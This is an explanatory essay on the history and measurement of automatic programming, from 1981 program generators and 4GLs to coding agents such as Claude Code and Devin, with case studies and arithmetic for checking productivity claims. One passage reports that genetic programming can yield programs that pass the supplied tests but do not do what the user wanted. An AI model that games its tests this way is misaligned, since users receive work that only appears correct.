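# Automatic programming since 1981: what was demonstrated and what was measured in use

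## The four kinds of automatic programming and the ways of testing them

Automatic programming means producing a working program from a description at a higher level than the code programmers currently write. What counts as higher keeps changing. Instructions that looked abstract in 1955 are routine code now, so the term has covered assemblers, compilers, the menu-driven business software of the early 1980s, programs produced by a process like artificial selection, and the language models that now edit whole projects. People predicted that many of these systems would soon make programmers unnecessary. Careful measurements of the systems in ordinary use have been rarer and have usually come later.

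### What the term has meant

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) traced the phrase "automatic programming" to a paper that Saul Gorn wrote in the 1940s at the Aberdeen Proving Ground, a US Army test site. Programmers then punched holes in paper tape themselves. Gorn proposed that they write a short code such as CLA and let the computer punch the holes, which is what an assembler does. The phrase later referred to compilers for languages such as FORTRAN and ALGOL. Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

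Parnas, a software engineer, had an argument behind the jibe. He had just resigned from a panel advising on computing for the US missile-defence programme, and wanted to show that no new technique would rescue its software. If a specification, the statement of what a program must do, describes an algorithm, then writing it is already programming. If it doesn't, the machine has to find the algorithm, and Parnas expected the resulting program to be woefully inefficient. People also make mistakes in specifications that leave out the algorithm, just as they do in code. This last point has held up much better than the one about efficiency, which has aged badly because computers are faster and language models routinely choose workable algorithms.

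Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the goal early. One part of Herbert Simon's Heuristic Compiler of 1961 compared the state a routine started from with the state it should reach, picked an operation that reduced the difference, and repeated. Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026), in *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, got the compiler running again from an old printout and found that this part had exactly two operations, LOAD and REPLACE. Simon was interested in what he could learn from it about the task of programming, and did not claim that it was a practical compiler.

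In *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, Rich and Waters (1992) gave what they called the "cocktail party" description of the field: an end user who knows only the application writes a brief requirement, and a system with knowledge only of programming turns it into an efficient program. Such a system would serve end users directly, work in any domain and need no human help. Every approach they knew of gave up one of these goals. Very high-level languages did not serve end users directly, program generators were limited to particular domains, and programmers' assistants, which Rich and Waters built at MIT, needed human help.

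They also denied that a requirement, brief or long, could ever be complete. For a cash machine, it is easy to write that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and chooses an amount. That leaves out how every screen is laid out, where the bank keeps the passwords, how it protects them from its own staff, how fast the system must respond, and how it should handle each possible failure of the machine, the line or the central computer. A short description works only when whoever receives it knows enough to fill in the rest. *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (Balzer, 1985) included the same need in its definition of automatic programming, which requires some means of acquiring the specification as well as a compiler for it.

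### How each kind arrives at a program

A program generator turns menu choices or forms into code for a narrow class of programs, and a fourth-generation language (4GL) does much the same from short typed commands, mostly for databases and reports. Both descend from report generators such as IBM's RPG. By the time *An Analysis of Application Generators* (Horowitz, Kemper and Narasimhan, 1983) appeared, buyers could choose among NOMAD (begun in 1973), RAMIS, FOCUS and, for microcomputers, dBASE II (1980). The Last One, a generator launched in 1981, worked from menus. The user first describes the fields, their types and how the records relate. A list of every employee's name and salary then takes two lines, one naming the file and one naming the fields. The system supplies the code that opens the file, steps through the records, extracts the fields and lays out the page. Its makers wrote those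 parts in advance, so it works well for jobs they foresaw but is of little use for others.

An expert system applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists, in this case programmers. Barstow's *An Experiment in Knowledge-based Automatic Programming* describes PECOS, a system of the late 1970s with about four hundred rules. Given an abstract algorithm that needed to record which items were paired, PECOS could apply rules for storing the pairs as a table, as a set, or in several other forms, and it kept applying rules until it had produced code. KBEmacs, a related 1984 system from MIT, stored standard program fragments with parts left blank, which the programmer called for by name in stylised English. According to Shrager and colleagues, it had a few dozen fragments, while its builders thought a practical tool would need many hundreds. All such systems are limited by how much knowledge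 people have encoded in them.

Genetic programming, which John Koza named and popularised around 1990, searches for programs by mutating and recombining them. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists what a person must supply before a run, including the variables and constants, the basic functions, and a fitness measure for scoring programs. The computer then generates a population of random programs, runs and scores each one, and builds the next generation by copying the better ones, swapping parts between them and altering pieces at random. After enough rounds, a program that solves the problem often turns up. The search has only the fitness measure to indicate what the user wants, so it can produce a program that passes the supplied tests but doesn't do what the user wanted. Such a program is plausible but not correct, and critics later found this problem in GenProg, an evolutionary system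 for repairing bugs.

A coding agent is built on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code. Earlier neural systems treated programming as translation from English to code, according to the review *Automatic Programming* (2024). *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models* (Liventsev, Grishina and colleagues, 2023) added a loop in which the model wrote a program from a description and some sample inputs and outputs, the system ran it, and the model repaired the failures. This beat both genetic programming and a single attempt by the model. Today's agents run that kind of loop over whole projects, reading files, editing code and running commands until they judge the task done. One such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, did much of the work of reviving the Heuristic Compiler. It added eleven missing operations to an interpreter for Simon's old language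 and repaired several others, and the 1961 program then reproduced code that Simon had published in 1963. Having published code to compare against mattered because an agent's own judgement that it has finished is weak evidence that it has.

Rich and Waters wrote in 1992 that conversation in natural language was far beyond the abilities of artificial intelligence. Coding agents now normally take plain English as input, and they come by far the closest of the four technologies to the cocktail-party description. Someone or something must still settle all the details left unstated in the cash machine example.

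### What each kind of evidence can show

Gray (1986), in *Guide to the Selection and Use of Fourth Generation Languages*, written for the US National Bureau of Standards, reported that 4GLs had "not proved to be the panacea", though the literature often described them as saviours of data processing. Gray told managers to examine their last few candidates through benchmarks, pilot tests, vendor demonstrations and the opinions of other users. The available methods now also include two stronger designs, the randomised trial and the difference-in-differences study. The value of any of these methods depends mostly on who chose the tasks and whether anyone observed the same kind of work without the tool.

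In a demonstration, a system performs tasks chosen by the people who built or sell it. This proves that the system can do something at least once, which is informative, especially if people had thought it impossible, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails. When Parnas looked closely at rule-based programs, he found that the rules handled a few obvious cases. The author had demonstrated those and described the rest as extensions for future researchers.

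This can mislead even when everyone is honest. In *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1984), Barstow candidly described a system that wrote programs for interpreting measurements from oil wells. It produced in seconds or minutes programs that typically took analysts hours or days, but it never came into widespread use. It accepted only equations, while some of the work also needed sequential steps and conditions. Barstow's group had also examined the interpretation programs already in service. In a typical one, only about a quarter of the calculating code carried out the central model, and this was roughly the part the new system covered. The rest handled special situations, such as a computed saturation above 100%.

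A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, and it exposes failures because a system has to attempt every task. Even the small self-test that came with KBEmacs, which ran six command sequences and compared the generated code with the expected code, recorded three successes and three failures in December 1984. Evolved programs have usually been tested on a set of 29 problems that Helmuth and Spector published in 2015. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 54 papers that used the set and found that evolutionary methods could already solve most of the problems. Such results help compare methods, but they are little evidence of how well a method would work in a payroll department, because each problem comes with a settled specification and scoring already written, and ordinary work seldom does. Years of tuning against the same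 tasks can also raise scores without raising ability elsewhere.

A vendor pilot tries the tool in a customer's own project, with real tasks and users and messy old data. It can expose problems fitting the tool to the customer's work that no benchmark contains. But the vendor often picks the site, sends its best people to help, and decides whether to release the results. Most pilots also lack a comparison group, so the effects of other changes made during the pilot are credited to the tool. Gray thought pilots and benchmarks were worth the effort mainly for large purchases.

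Surveys are cheap and can reach thousands of people. They work well for finding out who uses a tool, what they use it for, and what annoys them about it. They measure time saved poorly, because respondents have to estimate how long the work would have taken without the tool, and people who abandoned it may not answer. Averages can also hide differences between users. Gray distinguished the manager who opens a 4GL every couple of months from the clerk who runs reports with it constantly, and a feature that suits one may be useless to the other.

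In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool by chance, either to developers or, as the evaluation group METR did in its 2025 trial, to individual tasks. Because chance alone decides the split, the average difference between the two sets estimates the tool's effect, give or take statistical error. The trial therefore provides a baseline of what the same people would have achieved without the tool, which none of the cheaper methods reliably provides. The estimate applies to the people, tasks and version of the tool in the trial. Trials tend to be small and short, so they provide little evidence about what happens once a team has reorganised itself around the tool.

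Companies rarely draw lots when they buy software. They give it to some teams first, and a difference-in-differences study makes use of that by comparing changes:

effect = (after − before, teams with the tool) − (after − before, teams without it)

Suppose teams with the tool go from 10 finished changes a week to 14, while teams without it go from 10 to 12. A before-and-after comparison gives an estimated effect of 4 changes a week. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other teams' gain of 2, so its estimate is 2. This method can cover thousands of people over many months of ordinary work, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That assumption fails if the keenest teams were already speeding up and asked for the tool first.

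The stronger designs take longer. A demonstration can show the current system, but a careful field measurement, which studies people using a tool on their own work, may describe a version that its users have since replaced.

### What the usual measures count

A well-designed study can still measure the wrong thing. Task time is the most natural measure, and researchers often report it as a speed ratio, the time without the tool divided by the time with it. A job cut from 60 minutes to 40 has a ratio of 1.5. If timing stops when the code first runs, the measure leaves out review, repairs and the effort the next person needs to understand the result. It can also leave out benefits. Horowitz and colleagues argued that generators would simplify maintenance because people would change the short specification instead of the code, and timing how long it takes to write a new program can't test that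 claim.

Lines of code are easy to count, but the count can understate or overstate how much a tool helps. Gray gives the example of printing a customer list, which takes 3 lines in a hypothetical 4GL and 19 in BASIC. Measured in lines, the 4GL cut output by more than four fifths, even though it plainly helped. Coding agents can inflate the count by producing many lines that nobody needed.

A commit is one saved batch of changes in a project's history. Commit size depends on habit, so an agent can raise the count just by saving after every small step. A pull request is a proposed code change submitted for review, and a project merges the ones it accepts. Counting merged pull requests is better because in most projects somebody had to approve them, but the count doesn't reflect their size, the hours colleagues spent reviewing them, or the defects that appeared a month later. Releases, the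 finished versions that reach users, come closest to what customers pay for, but they are infrequent, and their dates depend on testing, marketing and much else besides coding. The pass-through is the share of a coding gain that reaches released software, and it can be well below one.

A reader can judge a claim about any of these systems by first stating it in a form that could turn out false, then finding out which tasks the builders showed, how much human work those demonstrations required, and what counted as a correct program. The next questions are what people would have achieved without the tool, how much of the code reached released software, and what happened after the first year. The last step before making an estimate for one's own work is to check whether the field studies understate the tool.

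## Writing the claim down so that it can be checked

Advertisements for programming tools seldom make claims that could be proved false. A typical one appears in Haacked's *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers* (2009), where a programmer mocks a product that would supposedly let business analysts build applications "10 times as fast" without programmers. The figure sounds exact but has no stated baseline. The baseline can't be the analysts' own earlier speed if they built no applications before, and if it is the speed of programmers, a buyer needs to know which programmers, using which tools, to build what. There is also no date after which a buyer could say the claim had failed.

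A checkable claim has a unit, a population, a comparison and a date. Here is one way of supplying them for the 2009 slogan:

> By June 2010, business analysts at mid-sized insurers who have had two weeks' training will need a median of one tenth of the working hours that the same insurers' programmers need for internal applications of similar size. The count starts at the agreed request and ends when the application has run for a month.

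The vendor might object to this wording and could then propose another. Using the median keeps one unusually good afternoon from determining the result, and counting a month of use includes the repairs. If the timesheets then showed that the analysts needed a third of the hours, the claim would still be false, even though most insurers would gladly pay for a threefold gain.

Most claims about automatic programming use one of four units: time per task, programmers replaced, tenfold productivity, or the share of code that a machine wrote. Converting one into another requires knowing a good deal about how people spend their working hours.

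### Time per task

Task time is the easiest of these to measure, and people still garble it, because a percentage of time saved is different from a percentage of speed gained. The conversion is:

speed ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − fraction of time saved)

Extra time counts as a negative saving. Trials of AI coding tools have reported 55.8% less time, 18% less and 19% more, which convert as follows:

| Change in task time | New time for a 100-minute job | Speed ratio |
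|---|---|---|
| 55.8% less | 44.2 minutes | 2.26 |
| 18% less | 82 minutes | 1.22 |
| 19% more | 119 minutes | 0.84 |

A headline reading "55.8% faster" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the time fell by 55.8%, which gives a speed ratio of 2.26, or that the speed rose by 55.8%, which gives a ratio of 1.56 and cuts the time by about 36%. The ratio also grows faster when the time saved is already large. Going from 10% of time saved to 20% moves the ratio from 1.11 to 1.25, while going from 80% to 90% moves it from 5 to 10.

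Averaging ratios causes a worse error. Suppose two developers each have a job that used to take 100 minutes, and one now takes 50 minutes while the other takes 200. Their speed ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 and look like a gain. But their total time has risen from 200 minutes to 250, a ratio of 0.8. Adding up the minutes before dividing avoids this error.

Even a correct ratio applies only to the tasks that somebody timed. If those tasks fill half of a programmer's week and the rest of the work takes as long as before, a ratio of 2.26 on the timed tasks gives a ratio of about 1.39 for the whole week.

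### Programmers replaced

James Martin, a consultant and writer on computing, made the boldest claim of the 4GL era in the title of his book *Application Development Without Programmers* (Martin, 1982). His preface was more careful. In passages quoted in a blog post of the same name (Willison, 2025), Martin argued that computers had become cheaper than people, and that the number of programmers available per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers". These passages contain no dates or numbers.

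The number of programmers per computer is an odd measure because it can fall sharply while the number of programmers grows. Something similar was happening in New Zealand when a newspaper article of August 1983, *Want to be a programmer?*, quoted a Dr Boswell on the country's boom. The number of firms listed as owning computers had risen from 120 in 1980 to 600 in 1982, and the number of people who gave their occupation as computer operating had tripled since 1971, from 2,050 to 6,213. Boswell still expected fewer openings for programmers, because buyers could choose among 38 programming aids to "help get rid of programmers". He expected that the remaining programmers would have to be smarter and do the nastier jobs.

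Such predictions did badly as forecasts of headcount. In 1997, fifteen years after Martin's book, Stanford News reported that Tessler and Barr, who were following the supply of American software workers, thought computer science programmes could triple their output of graduates and still leave a shortage. This rules out the literal reading of Martin's title, at least for the period in which a manager of 1982 would have acted on it. 4GLs may still have replaced some programmers, since the shortage might have been larger without them.

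Martin's sentence about computers, however, came true. Nearly everyone who owns a computer today runs it without employing a programmer. The main cause was packaged software, which programmers write once and sell to thousands or millions of customers. That is not the route the book's title advertised, so the accuracy of the forecast is not evidence for the product that inspired it.

A present-day claim that a tool has replaced programmers needs the same treatment. It should compare the number of people the company employs with the number it would have employed without the tool. Last year's headcount isn't a reliable estimate of that second number if orders have doubled or interest rates have risen since then.

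### Tenfold productivity

The best-known sceptical forecast came from Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. In *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), he predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. The forecast takes a good form because it specifies the size of the improvement and a deadline, and one well-documented counterexample would have refuted it. Its weakness is that Brooks had no measurement of productivity in 1986 to compare with 1996.

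He made a second, much less quoted forecast in the same paper. He thought that a disciplined effort to develop and spread the many innovations already under way should together yield a tenfold improvement.

If a tool removes a fraction *f* of a project's effort and leaves the rest unchanged, the speed ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), so a tenfold gain requires *f* to be at least nine tenths. Brooks doubted that expressing a design in code took nearly that much of the work, because he thought the hard part was settling the design. In a 1995 chapter looking back on *No Silver Bullet*, he put the figure at about half or less, which would limit the gain from perfect code-writing to about twofold. He called this "my opinion, and that is all", and pointed out that measurement could in principle settle the question.

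In the 1995 chapter, Brooks also assessed his own prediction. He said he would believe in a tenfold tool once a user with no stake in it reported a tenfold gain, and nobody had. Ed Yourdon, a well-known consultant, reported seeing fivefold improvements, but this was half the tenfold gain and came from two developments combined, workstations and software tools. Tom DeMarco, another consultant, had seen no organisation achieve a tenfold gain even with all the new techniques together. In his *Preface to the 20th Anniversary Edition* of *The Mythical Man-Month*, with a year of the decade left, Brooks judged that his prediction "seems safe". He conceded that the optimistic forecast had so far proved too optimistic.

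This is testimony that the forecaster collected from colleagues. It would be weak evidence on whether tools gave a gain of 20% or 40%. It is stronger evidence than it looks on a tenfold gain, because many people were selling solutions and had every reason to present a customer who had achieved one.

The computer scientist David Harel objected that Brooks had judged each candidate in isolation and allowed only ten years. Brooks replied that the promoters had set those terms. They made extravagant claims for one technique at a time, and he could recall none who told customers to invest now and expect gains after a decade. That seems fair as a reply to salesmen, but the same terms limit how the forecast applies today. It expired in 1996, and its success is no evidence about coding agents, which can do some of the design and testing as well as write code. The nine-tenths condition still holds,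 but someone has to estimate the fraction again.

Whether Brooks's forecast held depends partly on how packaged software is counted. Brooks wrote that the most dramatic way to make business programmers more productive was to buy from a shop what they would have built. A firm that replaced a custom system with a cheap package could easily have cut the cost of its software more than tenfold. Brooks classed this as avoiding construction, so his forecast holds if the measure is productivity in building software, but it is much more doubtful if the measure is what the customer pays for a working application.

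Four years after Brooks's review, the software engineer Robert Glass examined the published research on seven celebrated improvements, including 4GLs, object-oriented programming and CASE tools (software that supports or automates analysis, design and code generation). Promoters had claimed gains of "orders of magnitude". The measured benefits typically ran from 5% to 70%, averaging around 20% to 25%, although a few results, including one for 4GLs, were several times higher.

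The average is rough, because it pools gains in productivity with gains in quality, and for some techniques hardly anyone had measured anything. Glass added that a technique without evidence was not necessarily worthless. Still, if each improvement raised productivity by 25% and the gains compounded fully, seven improvements would give a factor of 4.8, about what Yourdon had seen. A factor of ten would take ten or eleven improvements. Brooks's optimistic forecast was therefore not absurd, but it required firms to adopt nearly all the techniques and the gains not to overlap.

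A tenfold difference can also come from the programmers being compared. Barr told Stanford News that, according to studies, the best programmers were ten times as productive as the average. If a vendor gives a tool to one of the best programmers and compares the result with an average programmer's, it can report a tenfold difference even if the tool has no effect.

### Share of code written by machine

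The newest unit is the percentage of code that a machine wrote, and it implies no particular gain in productivity. If a team used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand and an agent now writes 900 of the 1,000, the machine's share is 90% but the output hasn't changed. The team gains only if instructing the agent and reading its code takes less time than writing those 900 lines did. If the team instead keeps writing its 1,000 lines while an agent adds 9,000, the share is again 90% but there is ten times as much code, and the extra code may not be wanted.

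In the early 1950s "code" meant machine instructions, and by that definition compilers have written almost all code for decades. Brooks reported in 1986 that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. The share of code written by compilers was therefore close to 100% when the productivity gain was perhaps fivefold, and that share could rise no further however much programmers improved afterwards.

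Anthropic has published figures for both the share of its code that Claude writes and the volume of code its engineers merge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged as of May. According to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, the company's revised listing documents put Claude's share of contributions above 90% for September and the code per engineer per day in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 average. The share rose by about ten points while the volume went up more than fivefold. The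 two volume figures may differ in method, since one describes a typical engineer, but no plausible adjustment would make the share rise in proportion to the volume.

Productivity is a third quantity. When the volume stood at eight times the 2024 level, the median of 130 research staff in an internal poll estimated that their output was about four times as large. The true gain could be far from four, because the poll relied on self-estimates and the line count came from a different group. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) helps explain why volume grows faster than productivity. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Even when an agent writes every line, a person's time can still limit how much useful work gets done. Chen and Stratton's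 *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which covered 718 firms, found that agents raised coding productivity but that the gains did not fully carry over into software output.

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) paraphrases a March 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of production code within six months. The paraphrase includes a unit, a number and a deadline of September 2025, but doesn't specify whose code.

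If he meant everyone's code, the forecast failed. Google's chief executive said AI generated 50% of the company's new code in the fall of 2025 and 75% the next April, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Few companies were better placed to reach 90%. In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, respondents estimated an average share of 42% for 2025, including code that AI had only "significantly assisted". *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reported that the share was still only 47% in a JetBrains survey a year after the deadline.

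Survey averages probably understate AI's share of all code, because they may count each developer equally. If AI writes 10 of one developer's 100 lines and 900 of another's 1,000, the average share is 50%, but AI wrote 83% of the code. This gap could be large because agents increase the output of their heaviest users. Nobody has measured the industry-wide share.

For Anthropic alone, the forecast came true late or roughly on time, depending on what one counts. In January 2026 the company reported more than 90% for the software behind new versions of Claude. That same month, Fortune (2026) reported a post on X in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said his own share had been 100% for over two months and put the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". The figure for merged production code in May was only "more than 80%", though the share had not fallen. The Decoder reported that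 Anthropic's leaders put it above 90% if scripts and experimental code were included, so the figures differ partly because they count different code and partly because Cherny's estimate was loose. Counting only merged production code, the company passed 90% by September 2026, at most a year after the deadline.

Amodei still deserves considerable credit. Claude's share of Anthropic's production code was in the low single digits before February 2025, and many engineers were sceptical of the forecast. A prediction of 20% for Anthropic by the following year would have been much further off. But the forecast was about who writes the code, so its near-success at one company doesn't establish a tenfold gain there or anywhere else.

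In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei went further, saying the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The longer deadline falls in January 2027. "Might" makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, and "most" could refer to tasks, working hours or decisions. To make the forecast checkable, someone could name a set of companies, take a random sample of the changes they released in January 2027, and count those in which a person did nothing after making the request.

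## Checking which tasks were shown

The builders of a tool naturally demonstrate it on jobs that it does well, usually from the class of programs they had in mind when they built it. Success on such a job is good evidence about similar jobs and poor evidence about the rest of a company's work. A weighted average shows how much this matters:

field success = sum of (share of workload × success rate on that kind of work)

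Suppose a tool succeeds on 90% of tasks like those in the demonstration, but such tasks make up only a tenth of the work, and it succeeds on 30% of everything else:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36

If one tenth of a company's tasks resemble those in a demonstration, and the tool succeeds on 90% of these and 30% of the rest, it will succeed on 36% of the company's tasks. The demonstration supplies at most the 90%. The company has to find the one tenth in its own records, and someone has to measure the 30% by trying the tool on the other tasks. Until someone does, the overall rate could be anywhere from 9%, if the tool fails at all the other tasks, to 99%, if it succeeds at all of them.

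Often the demonstration doesn't even show the 90%. If a tool succeeds on 30% of tasks and its makers try it on ten, the chance that they get at least one success to film is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

The formula treats tasks as separate jobs. If a single job contains a step of each kind and both must work, the success rates multiply, and the same tool finishes only 27% of such jobs, assuming the failures are independent. The result also depends on whether the shares count tasks, hours of work or computer time, a distinction that mattered a great deal in New Jersey.

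Controlled trials can be just as narrow. In the GitHub Copilot trial that produced the 55.8% time saving, every participant was asked to write the same small web server.

### The Last One

The Last One was named for the idea that nobody would need to write another program after it. It came from two men in Somerset with little training in computing. David James had learned Basic on a three-day course and then spent seven years and a personal fortune on an artificial intelligence project. Scotty Bambury ran a tyre business and thought he was charged ridiculous prices for changes to its software. Tebbutt (1981), in an article also titled *The Last One*, wrote in the British magazine Personal Computer World that their system "will chomp out bug-free programs on receipt of a program design".

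The user began by describing the files, giving the name, length and type of each field. The user then built what the makers called a flowchart by choosing steps from menus. These steps included taking input from the keyboard, moving to the end of a file, and jumping to another step. For each step, the system prompted the user for any missing details, such as which field to search by or what arithmetic to do. It then wrote two versions of the program in Basic, one that followed the user's structure exactly and one rearranged for efficiency. It ran both and kept the better one.

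Printing a Christmas card list in alphabetical order with The Last One took eight steps. The user told the system to open the file, go to the start, sort it, read a record, jump to the last step if no records remained, print the record, jump back to the reading step, and stop. These steps are an algorithm, and anyone who can work out where the two jumps go is programming in Parnas's sense, although The Last One spared them the syntax of Basic and the details of handling files.

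Tebbutt watched it produce programs of 100 to 200 lines, mostly in five or six minutes, counting from when the user had finished entering the design. He called them "absolutely bug free", but explained that if a program didn't work properly, the cause would be a logic fault in the user's design. That makes the claim much weaker than it sounds. A generator can easily avoid mistyped commands, but if the user put the tax calculation in the wrong place and every customer paid tax twice, the program would still count as free of bugs.

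Tebbutt, the magazine's editor, reported in a conference paper that April, *Development of The Last One* (Tebbutt, 1981), that he and his colleagues had spent a lot of time testing the system with James. They had found "a number of things which could be improved", but he didn't list them. He thought the product was "almost certain to beat the best programmer for both speed and accuracy", but he didn't describe any contest with a programmer, or any job the magazine had chosen to see whether the system would fail. His worked example in the February article looked up a record, multiplied a quantity by a price, added tax and updated two files. James had developed the product to generate programs for Bambury's business, so this example was close to its main purpose.

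James also used an unusual machine, an Ohio C3C with a 23-megabyte hard disk, at a time when many microcomputer owners stored their programs on cassettes. Earlier versions had run on the Apple, the Tandy and the PET, but in April the British government was still paying him to get the latest one running on a popular microcomputer. Tebbutt warned that it would be slower on cassettes and floppy disks.

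His forecasts were more modest than the name The Last One suggests. He thought the product would suit system designers and analysts who already programmed, and that they could profit from it within a couple of hours. Other people would have to learn to plan their work more strictly. He also expected the number of data processing jobs to grow.

The product was useful for routine business programs such as stock control and accounts, but not for games or word processors. Its code also tended to be slower and to need more memory than a programmer's. It might have suited nearly all the work of a small wholesaler who wanted only stock records and invoices, and might have been a bargain for that buyer, but it suited almost none of a games company's work. Tebbutt's reports contain no success rate for either kind of customer.

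The product went on sale in 1981 and later disappeared. *The last one* (1999), a short note in the management journal Work Study, recalled it as the package that was supposed to end programming and blamed hype for its disappearance. The writer was sure that it could easily have converted an acquaintance's old address files, a job that newer software had made difficult. The disappearance proves little by itself, since most microcomputer software of 1981 had gone by 1999. The American shortage of programmers sixteen years after the launch is much better evidence against the claim in the product's name.

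### Fourth-generation languages against Cobol

4GLs covered a wider range of business work than The Last One, and in the late 1980s researchers compared them with Cobol, the standard language for such work. Glass's survey gathered three of these studies, by Misra and Jalics, by Matos and Jalics, and by Verner and Tate. The results hardly look as if they concern the same kind of tool:

| What the researchers compared | One study's result for 4GLs | Another study's result for 4GLs |
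|---|---|---|
| Length of the program | 29% to 39% shorter than Cobol | 11 to 22 times smaller |
| Work needed to develop it | From 15% faster to 90% slower | 4 to 5 times less effort |
| Speed of the finished program | 15 to 174 times slower | From 6 times faster to 4 times slower |

If "90% slower" means that development took 90% longer, the speed ratio was 0.53 in the worst case and about 5 in the best. A manager who bought "a 4GL" based on the average could have got either result.

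The researchers blamed differences in what the languages could do. Cobol can handle any business application, but a particular 4GL may not be able to handle a given one. If a report must apply three exceptions the 4GL's designers didn't anticipate, the programmer has to work around the built-in commands, which can take longer than writing the whole report in Cobol. The formula therefore predicts the kind of spread seen in the table when each study tests a different mix of tools and tasks.

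In the study with the smallest savings in length, the 4GL programs were all about a third shorter than the Cobol versions, but they took anywhere from slightly less time to nearly twice as long to develop. A vendor who counted only lines would have reported a solid gain in every case, even where development took longer.

The three studies show that a demonstration of either extreme could have been honest, but they are too few to establish how often each result occurred in practice.

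A program that runs 174 times slower than its Cobol equivalent takes almost three hours to do a one-minute job. This might be tolerable for a monthly report, especially if it saved a week of programming, but it would be disastrous for a program that has to process a whole state's vehicle registrations every night.

### New Jersey's motor vehicle records

In 1983 New Jersey gave the accounting and consulting firm Price Waterhouse a $6.5 million contract, without competitive bids, to build a computer system for the state's Division of Motor Vehicles. Price Waterhouse wrote the system in Ideal, a 4GL from Applied Data Research of Princeton, and brought it into service in ten stages between January and June 1985. By October the system had a backlog of 1.4 million transactions, and thousands of licences and registrations were late, according to the Asbury Park Press' *Panel votes to subpoena witness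 in computer probe* (1985). A senior lawyer for the state called Ideal "grossly inadequate" for the job. Police could stop drivers who had renewed their registrations, because the police computer still showed the old ones.

Ideal's maker had more than 600 customers for it and still defended the choice of Ideal after the failure. The sworn testimony in the New Jersey Assembly Law, Public Safety and Defense Committee's *Public Hearing* (1985) gives a good account of how such a widely used tool could fail here.

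The state's technicians had tried Ideal in the spring of 1984 and found that it used too much of the computer's capacity. Robert Meybohm, then acting head of the division that ran the data centre, testified that he had warned Price Waterhouse of a considerable risk in May or June 1984. The firm's advisers had talked to the vendor and expected new releases of Ideal to fix the problem. Meybohm said he had also warned Robert Kline, the motor vehicle official in charge of the project. Kline, however, told the committee that nobody in his division knew until July 1985, when all of the system was in place, that it wouldn't work, the Asbury Park Press reported. Both accounts could be true, since Meybohm had warned of a risk and not of certain failure.

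In November and December 1984 the state and Price Waterhouse held a trial run of the parts of the new system that were ready. Motor vehicle staff stopped their normal work at three in the afternoon and entered transactions until eight. Licences and registrations came out correctly, so a demonstration that checked only the output would have been a success. But Meybohm recalled that fewer than 10% of the transactions finished within ten seconds, and his division's goal was under five. He was speaking from memory and promised to send the committee the documented results.

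John Singel, Price Waterhouse's technical adviser on the project, remembered the tests more favourably. After some adjustments, he said, the system ran well apart from a delay when users signed on, and the testers gradually raised the number of terminals from 40 to about 150, the most they could find operators for. At least one test handled nearly as many transactions as the firm expected in real use. He admitted that this had fooled them, because Ideal proved much more sensitive to the number of connected terminals than to the number of transactions.

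About half of the programming was complete before Price Waterhouse began these tests, and another quarter or more was under way. By the time the firm considered alternatives, changing the language meant replacing code it had already written.

The repair shows which parts of the system suited Ideal. Price Waterhouse began rewriting the heaviest Ideal programs in Cobol, starting with two that updated registrations and titles. As an illustration, Singel told the Assembly committee that if there were 100 overnight programs, six of them might use 90% of the machine's time, and rewriting the other 94 would gain almost nothing. A program that ran for three minutes was probably better left in Ideal, which made it easier to change. Joseph Farrelly of Applied Data Research recommended much the same mixture, with Ideal for most of the system and Cobol for the high-volume parts. He said his company had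 been advising this since the previous autumn, though Singel recalled only a casual remark about the number of terminals.

Singel's numbers were illustrative, but we can use them to test the formula. Suppose Ideal was fine for the 94 light programs and useless for the six heavy ones. Its success rate would be 94% by number of programs but only 10% by machine time. Someone who picked a program at random for a demonstration would probably have picked one that ran well, so random choice isn't enough if it draws from the wrong list. Both percentages also overstate how well the system worked for New Jersey's drivers, because the slow updates left the central records out of date for everyone who relied on them.

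All the main witnesses had something to protect. Price Waterhouse was paying for repairs, Applied Data Research had a product to sell, and Meybohm's division had lost control of the project before it failed. Their accounts of who warned whom are therefore less reliable than their agreement on the remedy. The remedy reflected badly on Price Waterhouse because it implied that the firm should have used Cobol for the heavy programs from the start.

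### Devin

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, a coding agent that it called the first AI software engineer. In the launch video, its chief executive asked Devin to compare the performance of a language model on several hosting services. Devin made a plan, wrote the code, hit an error, added a line to help find the cause, fixed the problem and published a website with the results. At the time, few people had seen software do all of this without help.

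Cognition also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real issues in open-source Python projects, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system working without help. Devin therefore failed on about six problems out of seven, which viewers could not have inferred from the video alone.

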